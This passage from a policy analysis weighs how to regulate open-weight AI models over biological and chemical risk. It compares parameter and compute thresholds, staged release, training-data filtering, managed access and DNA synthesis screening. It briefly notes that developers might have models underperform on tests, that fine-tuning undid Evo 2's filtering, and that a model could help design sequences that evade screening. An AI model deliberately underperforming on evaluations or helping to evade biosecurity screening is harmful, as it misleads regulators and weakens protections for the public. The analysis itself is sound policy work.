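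Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking ability of new models. The timing is consistent with the companies responding to the draft, but they may also have had commercial reasons.

### Whether the scaling evidence supports these triggers

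Size has advantages as a trigger for rules aimed at stored knowledge. On Li's test of obscure facts, total parameters explained most of the variation between models, and accuracy at a fixed size hardly improved over time. At his central estimate of 0.13 points a month, three years of progress would add less than 5 points, about as much as one doubling in size. A parameter limit aimed at recall would therefore go out of date slowly. Anyone can also count the parameters of a published model, and a developer cannot lower the count by making the model underperform on a test.

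Training compute is a poorer guide to stored knowledge in mixture-of-experts models, because compute depends on active parameters while recall depends more on total parameters. The largest Llama 3 model would pass the compute threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk after about 4 trillion training tokens, but Beam, the open-weight model that came first on SecureBio's human-pathogen test, would need about 71 trillion. Beam's main training used only about a third of the threshold amount, so the model falls below the threshold unless later training roughly tripled its total compute.

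China's two numerical triggers differ in the same way. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, but none that had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October; the most heavily trained used about 2 × 10²⁵. A parameter limit covers these four models, though a developer could design one to fall just below it. Accuracy rises smoothly with the logarithm of size, so the evidence doesn't point to a natural place for such a limit. On Li's line, a model with 1.9 trillion parameters would score less than half a point below one with 2 trillion.

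Both kinds of trigger work less well for abilities that depend on reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model from 2025 matched the 405-billion-parameter Llama on WMDP chemistry. If training efficiency hypothetically doubled every year, after three years a developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model as capable as one that once required 8 × 10²⁵. A fixed compute threshold would then exempt increasingly capable models.

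Specialised biological models are another gap. They learn mostly from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and they are usually open and smaller than leading language models. The EU's compute trigger applies only to general-purpose models, so it does not cover a model that handles only proteins. The 2023 American order set a separate threshold for biological models, a thousand times lower than its general one. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

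China's ranking trigger could cover a small but capable model. However, it is vague, because the draft names no ranking body and, as ChinaTalk points out, different rankings often disagree. A model could also qualify through one narrow measure, or through heavy use, without having any dangerous ability.

Size and compute are therefore better for deciding which models to test than which to publish. A testing rule can set a lower threshold than a ban, because a developer it covers by mistake has to pay for some tests but can still release the model. The rule also needs a way to cover smaller models that do well on biology tests.

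### Staged release, filtering, managed access and DNA screening

Staged release means giving people limited access first and publishing the weights later if no serious problem appears. OpenAI did this by size with GPT-2 in 2019, starting with 124 million parameters in February and reaching the full 1.5 billion in November. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a much shorter version. Delay is worthwhile if:

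chance of discovering a serious danger × harm avoided > benefit lost by waiting

The first term depends on how the developer uses the time. If it runs no tests with safeguards removed, waiting will reveal little. The harm avoided also shrinks if a rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

The Manhattan Institute proposes that leading laboratories publish capable open-weight models at predictable intervals, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. In exchange, the laboratories would get the protection from competition law that they want in order to cooperate on security. The releases would reduce reliance on Chinese models. How well the evaluation measured biological risk would depend on whether the evaluators tested the model with its refusals removed.

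Filtering the training data suits open weights best because the protection is built into the model. In experiments, filtered language models lost much of their specialist knowledge but little other ability, though they could still use a paper supplied in the prompt. The evidence for biological models is less encouraging. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering worked well and selectively in protein models, but the effect did not necessarily survive further training. Chan and colleagues describe a similar result for Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers trained it further on data from 110 such viruses and gave it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that escape immunity.

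Managed access gives vetted users abilities that the public does not have. Guerra told RAND that science already has a precedent in human genome data, which researchers can use under controls that protect privacy. Amodei has suggested building on the procedures that pharmaceutical companies follow for dangerous materials. Managed access preserves legitimate research better than refusing everyone, but it can exclude independent scientists and people at poorer institutions. It also depends on keeping the weights private. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights leaked online within about a week.

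DNA synthesis screening applies equally whether a customer used a closed model, an open one or none. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and can check who is buying. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. They also warn that a model can help design a sequence that works like a dangerous one but looks different, which similarity-based screening may miss. People could also avoid suppliers' checks by making DNA on site with benchtop machines. The White House's 2024 screening framework covered only purchases made with federal research money, and screening does nothing to stop people from obtaining pathogens from nature or making chemical or radiological weapons.

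Because every option has gaps, RAND (2026) proposes nine measures that together create obstacles along the whole route to an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four independent barriers each stop half of the attempts that reach them, so that one attempt in 16 succeeds. If publishing a model's weights removes one barrier, one in eight succeeds, and the success rate would double in the same way however many barriers remained.

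Real barriers are not independent, since one model could weaken two at once by helping someone both make a weapon and evade biosecurity controls, which Guerra lists as separate dangers. A government that expects open models to keep improving therefore has reason to strengthen DNA screening before they improve, and to test whether new models help people evade it. Guerra does not expect safeguards on models to slow a state with a sophisticated weapons programme. She puts more hope in detecting an attack early and identifying who was responsible, which might deter such a state.
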